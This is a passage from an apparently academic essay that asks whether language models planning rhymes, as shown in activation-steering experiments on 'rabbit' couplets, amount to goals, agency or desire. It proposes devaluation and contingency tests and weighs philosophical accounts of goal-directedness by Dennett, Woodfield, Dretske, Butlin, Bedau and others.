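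When "rabbit" was removed, the model could fall back on "habit" without checking that it rhymed. "Habit" was already active at the newline, and the rhyme sound had helped to activate it. So the surviving rhyme doesn't by itself show that the model was aiming for a rhyme.

One account therefore covers both results. The rhyme sound influences which words become candidates, and after that the model writes towards whichever candidate is active. An injected word arrives after the selection and so avoids it. In the same way, if a stranger adds paint to the shopping list, a helper who has never seen the recipe buys paint. The list still serves the recipe, but only because of how the cook wrote it. (This account is an inference from the published results.)

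### Whether the steering overwrote the evaluation

A defender of the hierarchy can reply that the model registered the bad rhyme but the injection overrode it. Adams and Dickinson changed the food's value to the rats without manipulating their lever pressing. Injecting "green" may instead force the response directly, like pushing a rat's paw down on the lever.

This reply is stronger for the experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote lines ending in "mouse" or "house". Neither word rhymes with "grab it", but this may not be a second failed devaluation test, because the researchers had replaced both "rabbit" and "habit" in the description of the model's activity with words that rhyme with each other. Judging by this edit, they may have replaced the old rhyme sound with a new one, in which case the model had no reason to avoid "mouse". One steered line ended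 "that of a mouse. (Slightly humorous context intended)". The description of the unsteered activity already mentioned humour, so the remark may not be an excuse for a bad rhyme, though it reads like one.

A model can sometimes still judge its own text while it is being steered. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that models steered off topic sometimes correct themselves partway through an answer, while the steering is still on. Some internal features become more active while the text is off topic, before the correction appears. The recent on-topic words explain roughly half of the quality of what follows, so part of the recovery is ordinary continuation. The rest is unexplained.

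The second line of a couplet leaves much less room for this. It has about eight words, and the bad rhyme is complete only at the last word, so a model that detected the problem there could not fix it within the line.

Varying the strength of the injection would help to settle the matter. If the rhyme still counts once a target is in place, a target that does not rhyme should need a stronger injection than one that does. At very high strengths both words would win, and the comparison would be useless. Researchers would have to find the right range for each model, since Jacopin found that the most effective strength varied 25-fold between combinations of model and transcoder. (The proposed comparison is an inference.)

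### Aims that someone else supplies

People also pursue goals that others have given them. If a sponsor insists that a line end in "green", the poet will write towards "green" whether or not it rhymes, and the poet still has a goal. By this argument, the model's goal after the injection was the word itself, and the model failed the devaluation test only because the test assumed a different goal.

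That reply is fair, but it treats the word as the goal in the "green" lines, while the "habit" line counts as flexible only if the goal is the rhyme. If a defender can choose the goal after seeing the line, no line will ever be a counterexample. Even "hare" in place of "rabbit" could count as success in reaching an animal.

A poet who was told to use a particular word but still cared about the rhyme would also try to do both. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the line "Upon the meadow, green and bright" would include the injected word and keep the rhyme. About 30% of the lines in the 25 poems did not end in the injected word, and any compromises of this kind should be among them.

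Such a line would need careful handling, though. When Jacopin injected "around" into Gemma 2 2B, a typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out." It contains the injected word and keeps the poem's own rhyme with "about", but the model had made no compromise. The injection forced the next word and then faded. A line that satisfies both demands is evidence of a compromise only if the same injection can control the ending in other poems. (The example and the criterion are inferences.)

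### The timid hare

With "rabbit" injected after "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "Soft and slow like a timid hare." The line failed if the goal was the word "rabbit", but achieved the goal with a different word if it was the animal or something close to it. Rhyme cannot explain the switch from "rabbit" to "hare", because neither word rhymes with "fall".

There is some evidence that features like these stand for meanings. Lindsey and colleagues found that the "green" feature responds to the word in many contexts, including misspellings, so it is not tied to one string of letters. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features were active in all three languages. A "rabbit" feature might likewise stand for the same meaning whichever word expresses it.

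But a meaning alone could not do the job that the hierarchy gives to the word. Hanna and Ameisen met a similar gap in their Spanish test of "el" and "la": the features they found for the coming noun responded to the English word, which has no gender. Likewise, "rabbit" and "hare" are close in meaning, but only "rabbit" rhymes with "habit". Either the feature at the newline also carries the sound, or the rhyme has a separate influence at the end of the line that picks "rabbit" over "hare". (The application to rhyme is an inference.)

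An experiment could separate the word from the meaning. Researchers would inject the same "rabbit" feature after each of these invented lines:

> The farmer breathed the frosty morning air,

> The children found the story very funny,

If the target is the word, both second lines should end in "rabbit". If the target is a meaning and the rhyme still counts, the lines should end in "hare" and "bunny", each matching its couplet's rhyme. That would show plasticity towards a rhyme with the meaning held constant. It would also answer the "green" result directly, because the rhyme would be affecting a target that the researchers had planted. The researchers would still need to check how often each ending occurs without steering.

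### Whether the target is only a forecast

Language models learn by predicting text, so one could object that their only goal is accurate prediction. On this view, a "rabbit" feature at the newline is a forecast of the model's own output. The model predicts that the line will end in "rabbit" and writes "like a" because those words are common in lines that end that way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of whether Claude models can report their internal states, comes close to this view when it explains a model's "intentions" as "a representation of its predicted output".

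The objection runs together what training rewards and what a representation does when the model writes. For a text $w_1, \dots, w_n$, ordinary training reduces the quantity

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

which is small when the model gives a high probability to each word that actually comes next. The formula does not mention later words or what the model should use them for. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan in those tasks where planning reduces this quantity enough to be worth the cost. That explains why the mechanism exists. It does not follow that the mechanism aims at prediction, just as a child who learned to swim for praise may now be swimming to reach a boat.

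Prediction is not even the whole of the training. Developers train chat models further to give good answers, and Maar and colleagues found that models with such training generally scored higher on their measures of planning than the base versions. And a writer whose only aim was to predict its own next word could succeed by repeating one word for ever. (The last point is an inference.)

A more careful objection, which leaves out the claim about ends, is that the target is only a forecast. This is true of some targets, such as the rhyme that Ma and Rui could read at the newline in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which hardly affected what those models wrote. In Gemma-3-27B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the target at the newline does influence the line, but that doesn't make it an aim, since a forecast of rain also influences whether people take umbrellas.

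The "green" lines do not favour the forecast over the aim. A good forecaster who knew that the first line of a couplet ended in "light" would give "green" almost no chance, and so should have resisted the injection as much as a poet would. Both accounts have to say that the steering was too strong. (This is an inference.)

A model can also represent a word that it is not about to write. In an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness*, models were told to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and they represented the word as they wrote. In Claude Opus 4.1, this representation had faded to its normal level by the last layer. In older models it was still present there, which the study compares to a "motor impulse".

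A single feature can also have different roles. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the expression (4 + 5) * 3, features that would normally make it write "9" served as a step towards 27. Whether a feature is an aim, a forecast or an intermediate result depends on how later computation uses it, and can't be determined just from what the feature represents.

Researchers could test whether the target is a forecast or an aim by forcing a few words into the line that make the target unlikely but still reachable. If it is a forecast, the model should start to represent a different ending, as a driver in traffic revises an estimated time of arrival. If it is an aim, the target should remain active and the next words should make it more likely again, as a driver with an appointment looks for a faster road. The activity at the newline cannot change once the model has computed it, so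 researchers would have to look for the revision at later words.

They could also compare writing with guessing. In one condition the model writes the second line. In the other, it reads the same line as a friend's unfinished work and has to guess the last word. A target in the second condition can only be a forecast, because the model has no control over the line. If the forced words revise the target in the same way in both conditions, there is little reason to call it an aim when the model writes. (The two comparisons are inferences.)

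One result fits both accounts, though it looks like evidence of an aim. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness*, researchers put a random word into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. It accepted the word as its own more often when the researchers had injected the word's concept into its activity before the word, but not when they injected it afterwards. The model's answer seems to depend on an earlier internal state, which could be a record of what it intended or of what it expected.

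### A devaluation test for rhymes

A clean devaluation test would change what an ending is worth and leave the first line and the target alone. The instructions can do this. (The two tests that follow, with their prompts and numbers, are inferences.)

> Write the second line of this couplet. It must rhyme with the first line.
> The sailor hung his lantern in the night,

> Write the second line of this couplet. It must not rhyme with the first line.
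> The sailor hung his lantern in the night,

At the newline after "night", researchers would inject "bright" in half of the runs and "green" in the other half, at the lowest strength that reliably controls the ending when the instructions do not mention rhyme. "Bright" is worth reaching only under the first instruction. "Green" is worth reaching only under the second. If $p$ is the share of lines that end in the injected word, the quantity to measure is

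$$D = \big[p(\text{bright} \mid \text{rhyme}) - p(\text{bright} \mid \text{no rhyme})\big] - \big[p(\text{green} \mid \text{rhyme}) - p(\text{green} \mid \text{no rhyme})\big]$$

If the injection works equally well whether or not the ending is useful, say 70% of the time in all four conditions, $D$ is zero. If the model reaches a useful target 80% of the time and a useless one 10% of the time, $D$ is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. A learned link between "night" and "bright" would not produce this result by itself, because the first line is the same in every condition. If one instruction makes steering easier in general, that effect cancels out.

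Researchers should also remove the last word and test whether the rest of the line leads to the target. A model might write a line that leads to "bright" but end it with another word, which would show that the rhyme affects only the last word and not the words leading up to it.

There is some evidence that a value stated in a prompt can change what a model writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a formula that rewarded even numbers and then asked it for a random odd number. It answered 42, and larger stated rewards made even answers more likely. But small changes to the prompt altered the effect, and it did not seem to occur in the publicly available version of the model.

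The test needs a model that can obey both instructions without steering and can rhyme on many different words. That rules out the smallest models. Jacopin's smallest models rhymed up to 78% of the time on the most favourable prompts, but only 1% to 26% when they had to use rhyme words other than their usual ones.

### A contingency test for rhymes

A contingency test would keep the rhyme desirable and change which words lead to it. In ordinary English, "golden" often leads to "light" and "heavy" to "stone". A prompt can reverse this by letting someone else supply the last word:

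> Write the second line of this rhyming couplet, but leave out its last word. End your part with "golden" or "heavy". After "golden", the printer will add "stone". After "heavy", the printer will add "light".
> The sailor hung his lantern in the night,

A model that chooses words for what they lead to should write a line like "And rowed for home beneath the low and heavy", so that the printer completes the rhyme with "light". Other versions of the prompt would restore the usual pairs or change the first line to "The sailor hung his lantern up alone".

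| First line ends in | "golden" brings "stone", "heavy" brings "light" | "golden" brings "light", "heavy" brings "stone" |
|---|---|---|
| "night" | "heavy" | "golden" |
| "alone" | "golden" | "heavy" |

The right choice depends on both the first line and the printer's rule. A model that relied on the usual pairs would succeed in the right-hand column and fail in the left-hand one. A model that always preferred the same word would be right in only half of the cases. The model would have to answer immediately, because if it could work out the solution in writing, the test would no longer be about whether it represents a target in advance.

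Conditional completion could also pass if its estimate of where each word leads takes the printer's rule into account, but a learned link between "light" and the words that usually precede it could not. To find out whether a target inside the model controls the choice, researchers would keep the "night" prompt with the reversed pairs and replace the internal target "light" with "stone" at the newline. If the model then switched from "heavy" to "golden", the target would be causing it to choose the word that leads to that target under a rule the model had only just read.

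## What more some accounts of goals and agency require

Suppose a model passed all of these tests with the carrot line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It would return to "rabbit" after a few forced words, drop the word when the instructions forbade a rhyme, and change its wording when a new rule changed which words lead to which endings. No published experiment has found a model that does all this, but imagining one helps separate the doubts that better experiments could remove from the doubts that would remain.

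Three claims about such a model are easy to confuse. The first is that it controls the ending, meaning that it makes the line end in "rabbit" despite disturbances. The second is that it is an agent, meaning that writing the line is something it does and not just something that happens in it. The third is that it wants the line to end in "rabbit". A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, yet few people would call it an agent or think it wants warmth.

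Dennett, Woodfield, Dretske and Bedau published their accounts decades before anyone found a planned rhyme in a language model, so applying those accounts to the carrot line is an inference. The objections and proposed tests without a named source are also inferences.

### Whether talk of goals predicts better

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the least demanding of these accounts. Someone who adopts the stance predicts what a system will do by treating it as having goals and beliefs and as acting sensibly on them. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) uses this idea to define a minimal kind of goal-directedness, in which a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. No deeper inner state is necessary. A chess program qualifies because describing it as trying to capture the queen can help people predict its moves.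 A pocket calculator does not qualify, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out or maintaining.

The imagined model qualifies too. Someone who thinks it is aiming at "rabbit" would expect the line to return to "rabbit" after the forced words, and would be right more often than someone who knows only that the model writes plausible text and so expects whatever ending suits those words. Dung suggests a different goal for models trained only on text, which is accurate prediction. That goal fits ordinary couplets well, but it fits poorly with the steered lines that ended in "green" after a first line ending in "light".

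One objection is that the usefulness of attributing goals depends on what else the observer knows. A researcher who can read the "rabbit" feature can predict the ending without mentioning goals. Dung replies that the patterns in behaviour are objective, whether or not anyone uses them to make predictions. But this leaves the larger problem that conditional completion and goal pursuit predict the same lines. A strict follower of Dennett would answer that there is then no further difference between them.

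Dung distinguishes minimal goal-directedness from goal-directed control, in which a system separately represents how valuable an outcome is and which actions lead to it, and combines the two. The devaluation test distinguishes goal-directed control from habit.

### A desire and a belief about means

Andrew Woodfield's account in *Teleology* (1976) centers on a similar pair of states. He argued that a creature does something in order to reach an end when it wants the end, believes the action will help bring it about, and acts because of both. Something without a mind in the full sense must instead act because of internal states that work like a desire and a belief.

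In the carrot line, the "rabbit" feature at the newline could be the desire-like state. The belief-like state would have to represent that "like a starving" leads to "rabbit". A single learned connection from "rabbit" to "like" would not be enough, since nothing in it could serve any other end. Dung adopts a more precise condition on beliefs, which is that a system's information must be separate enough from its motives to combine with different motives.

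The printer prompt could test this if the instructions sometimes forbade a rhyme. If "heavy" leads to "light" and "golden" leads to "stone", the model should use that same information to choose "heavy" when it must rhyme with "night" and "golden" when it must not.

It also matters whether "rabbit" is the right kind of state to be a desire. The philosopher Iwan Williams discusses a related question in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, where one of the features that distinguish intentions from beliefs is a directive function. An intention to write "rabbit" is supposed to bring the word about, while a belief that "rabbit" is coming is supposed to be correct. If the target is only a forecast, then on Woodfield's account the model has a belief about the ending but no desire for it.

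*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the best reason to resist any account of this type. Hill and colleagues argue that such an account defines goal-directedness by one possible explanation of it. Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids that an injury exposes. They can respond too late, too strongly or in the wrong place, so a response can be correct or mistaken, yet platelets have no beliefs or desires. Hill and colleagues therefore distinguish being goal-directed from having a goal, and leave the mechanism for scientists to discover.

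On this account, the carrot line could be goal-directed even if the model had no desire to write "rabbit". But a clot in the wrong place harms the body it belongs to, whereas a bad rhyme is a mistake by readers' standards.

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that matching a model's internal features with beliefs, desires or intentions is too fragile unless the evidence is grounded in behaviour. The "rabbit" feature, for example, also responds when the model merely reads about a rabbit, so only its effect on the line the model writes could justify calling it a desire.

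### What the model learned, and how

Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), required a particular kind of history. As Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the account, an output of type $B$ is an action if an internal state of type $R$ causes it and three conditions hold:

1. States of type $R$ are correlated with a feature $E$ of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce $B$ when it is in such a state.
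3. It learns this partly because $R$ is correlated with $E$.

Butlin gives the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of its visual system indicates red pellets. Pecking in that state brings palatable food, so the state comes to cause pecking. The state therefore controls the behaviour partly because of what it indicates.

The carrot line can meet these conditions. Let $R$ be the "rabbit" feature at the newline, $E$ the kind of couplet that tends to end in "rabbit", and $B$ the words "like a starving". If training strengthened the link from $R$ to $B$ because such couplets tend to continue that way, the words are an action on Dretske's account. The words of a line steered towards "green" are also an action if they depend on a link learned in the same way. The injected feature is then a false indication, and the model acts on it as the bird might peck at a red bead. But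 in both cases, the content of $R$ is closer to "this line will end in 'rabbit'" than to "let it end in 'rabbit'".

Dennett objected that it is unclear why the link must come from learning and not from evolution or design. Butlin's partial answer is that without the learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer.

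Butlin himself objects that the conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, learns to label pandas because one of its internal patterns correlates with pictures of pandas. It meets all three conditions but pursues no goal. Its labels don't affect which picture comes next, so it cannot choose a label based on what it will lead to.

He therefore requires learning that is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. Reinforcement learning, in which a system receives rewards for what it does, is sensitive in this way. In one version, Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and corrects it in the direction of

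$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward (not Dretske's internal state), $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the model receives a reward of 1 for completing the rhyme and nothing for any other word. At first, only writing "rabbit" after "starving" gains value, say 0.5. The next time the model writes "starving", it receives no immediate reward, but with $\gamma$ at 1 the correction is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. "Starving" gains value because it leads to "rabbit", and over further rounds the earlier word "like" gains value too.

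When a model trains on existing text, the text supplies each next word, so the model's predictions don't affect what comes next. Butlin concluded in 2022 that models with only this training are not agents. He wrote before the rhyme experiments, but he considered a similar case, in which a model learned "to select words partly by looking at which words could follow them". He argued that even this would not be agency if it served only to improve next-word prediction.

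For chat models, the answer is less clear. Butlin notes that developers gave one early example, InstructGPT, further training by reinforcement learning. If a model writes whole replies during such training, each word becomes part of the input for the next, and a reward can depend on the result. Butlin accepts a learning method that only records how much reward followed each action, without representing where the action leads. On his account, the carrot line could therefore be an action if rewards for whole replies shaped the link between "rabbit" and "like", but not if the link came from ordinary text and later training left it unchanged. Comparing the link before and after reinforcement learning would help to show which happened.

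That makes agency depend on something that cannot be detected in present behaviour. Two models could write the same line by the same internal steps, and only one would be acting. Butlin accepts this consequence. On his view, a system trained to copy an agent's every move is not an agent, and a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp is not one at first either. He argues that accounts based only on present reasoning have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement, because neither does much reasoning when it produces an output.

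*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead defines an agent by its present ability to model what the outcomes of its possible actions would be. However it was trained, a language model could meet this definition if it forecast where "like" and "a powerful" would each lead, but not if it had only a learned link from "rabbit" to "like".

### An end that is good for something

Bedau would ask whom the rhyme benefits. He holds that something can be good for a thing only if that thing has interests that don't depend on what anyone else values. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath, even though the whirlpool needs a steady supply of water to continue.

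A rhyme can be good for the person who asked for a couplet, and Bedau's account allows for this. When someone uses a marble in a bowl to check whether a table is stable, the marble becomes part of a goal-directed system that includes the user. Similarly, the carrot line can be part of a goal-directed system made up of the model and its reader. The rhyme can also be good for the model only if the model has interests, which no test of flexible means could establish.

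Bedau considers the objection that his account is circular, since some philosophers explain what is good for a thing by its natural purpose. He replies that there are other theories of value, and that two ideas can help explain each other even if each is part of the other's definition. A harder case for him is a person who pursues a grudge that harms everyone, including themselves, because the pursuit is plainly goal-directed but does nobody any good. A defender could say that revenge seems good to the person who seeks it, but then the person's desire would be what makes the pursuit goal-directed, as in Woodfield's account.

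### A system that keeps itself going

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama require a goal to shape the whole course of an action and to belong to a system that maintains itself. They illustrate this with a party guest who wants ginger ale in a favourite glass.

| Requirement | Example | The carrot line |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Finding a 50-euro note does not turn the walk before it into a search for money | Met if "rabbit" shapes the line from the start |
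| Modulated execution | Someone whose road to the shop is blocked takes another | Met if the model recovers from forced words |
| Meaningful termination | With the ginger ale in hand, the guest goes to look for the glass | Partly met if the line stops at "rabbit" and the model moves on |
| Self-maintenance | The drink also matters to the guest's comfort and sense of identity | Not met |

The requirement about termination adds a condition, missing from the earlier tests, on what happens after an action fails. The agent must try again, adjust, find a substitute, or give up and turn to another goal that makes sense given the failure. Blind repetition does not count. Claude Opus 4.6's line "that of a mouse in a house of a cat" does poorly on this requirement because it reached both injected words and then continued.

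A single mistake does not rule out goal-directedness, however. Barandiaran and Rama discuss infants of 8 to 12 months who have repeatedly found a toy at place A. When the infants watch an adult hide it at place B and then wait a few seconds, they still search at A. Barandiaran and Rama count this search as goal-directed, partly because infants look to the adult after failing and correct themselves over later trials. A fair test of a model would therefore let it continue after a failed rhyme, to see whether it revises the line.

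The carrot line clearly fails the requirement of self-maintenance. Barandiaran and Rama argue that in living things, particular goals ultimately help maintain an organised way of behaving, which can break down. A bad rhyme puts nothing of this kind at risk in a language model. Barandiaran and Rama accept that artefacts can be directed towards goals that designers or users assign, but deny that such systems have purposes of their own. *Transforming Agency* (2024) accordingly classes language models as automata, not autonomous agents.

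Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also argue that current systems lack genuine agency because they operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. Planned rhymes are an awkward case for this argument, since no programmer chose "rabbit" for the carrot couplet. The argument would have to apply to a broader objective, such as producing good text, under which the model chooses its own targets.

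One objection to requiring self-maintenance is that some goals work against survival, such as self-sacrifice, which Hill and colleagues mention. Barandiaran and Rama can reply that self-maintenance includes maintaining a pattern of behaviour, not only a body, so a soldier may die while keeping to a settled way of life. But the more broadly self-maintenance is defined, the less clear it is why a model that kept a stable character across conversations could not have it.

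### Measuring goal-directedness in models

Other researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness without first settling what an agent is. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the willingness to use one's capabilities towards a given goal, rather than success at the task. By this measure, most of the Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI models it tested were not fully goal-directed.

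A version for rhymes would separately measure whether a model can find words that lead to a given ending. Suppose it can do so for 90 of 100 endings when asked directly, but prepares for the ending in only 45 of 100 couplets. It would then be using about half of its ability. Without the separate measurement, one could not tell whether a line such as "a testament to yore" came from a lack of skill or a failure to use it. Even with that measurement, the evidence would not fully support the word "willingness", because a model that can find such words when asked directly may be unable to do so while writing verse.

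*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also treats capability as a possible confounder. It combines changes to an agent's environment with probes of its internal activity. The agent handled changes that left the task equally difficult, but its behaviour changed with harder tasks and with irrelevant cues that looked like goals. For a couplet, such a cue might be a plausible rhyme word placed elsewhere in the prompt.

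*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) treats the rhyme experiments as evidence that models anticipate what they will write. It warns that goal-like output is weak evidence of a goal, because models learn to imitate people who have goals, so it looks for a corresponding internal state. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view of an intention as a commitment to future action by an agent with limited resources. It also cites Goschke and Kuhl's (1993) finding that people recognise material from intentions they have not yet carried out more readily than material from completed ones. If a rhyme target works like an intention, its influence should also fall once the model has written the word.

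### From control to agency, and from agency to desire

Passing every test of flexible means would establish control. Each further step depends on the account.

| Account | What turns control into goal-directed action or agency | What would add desire |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Talk of goals predicts better than simpler descriptions | Nothing more, if talk of desires also predicts well |
| Woodfield | States like a desire and a belief cause the line | Already included, at least in a form like desire |
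| Dretske | A learned link from a state that indicates something | More than the three conditions for action |
| Butlin | Learning that is sensitive to later effects | More than the conditions for agency |
| Bedau | The end benefits the system or its user | A psychological attitude, which a plant lacks |
| Barandiaran and Rama | A goal shapes the whole action in a self-maintaining system | Not a separate step, but intentional agency requires reshaping one's own goals |

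The definition of agency in *Discovering Agents* requires less beyond control, since a system has to do little more than adapt when the effects of its actions change. Dung rates systems on five dimensions instead of giving a single answer: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning, and acting for reasons. The imagined model would do well on goal-directedness. It would have little autonomy, because it waits for a prompt, and little efficacy if it only produced text for people to read. It could count as planning if it had learned which words were useful for reaching other words. Acting for reasons would require more, such as an ability to reflect on those reasons and accept or reject them.

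Desire is harder to establish. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have robust internal representations, but that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. They find the evidence on those dispositions inconclusive. A rhyme target that lasts for eight words would be weak evidence of a stable desire, even if it controlled the choice of every word.

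*Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes a more direct test. Researchers asked models to choose between two outcomes, then gave them tasks in which better work could bring about the outcome they had said they preferred. The models' work did not improve, though its quality did change when the prompt urged more effort, assigned a role or suggested that the task was harmful. A similar experiment could make an outcome that a model says it prefers depend on the quality of its couplet. If the line led up to its rhyme no better than before, the model's skill at reaching "rabbit" would be no evidence that it wanted that outcome.

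Some philosophers would require more than means-end flexibility. *Desire homuncularism* suggests that language models may have rich models of the world but goals as thin as a thermostat's, making them, in Keith Frankish's phrase, "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt". *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* discusses a distinction many philosophers draw between genuine desires and others, so that satisfying a compulsion does not count as making someone's life go better. If a model ends a line with an injected "green" even though it spoils the rhyme, that target looks more like a compulsion. A model that dropped useless targets would avoid this comparison, but it could still lack genuine desires if, as one possible view holds, they must be connected to conscious experience.
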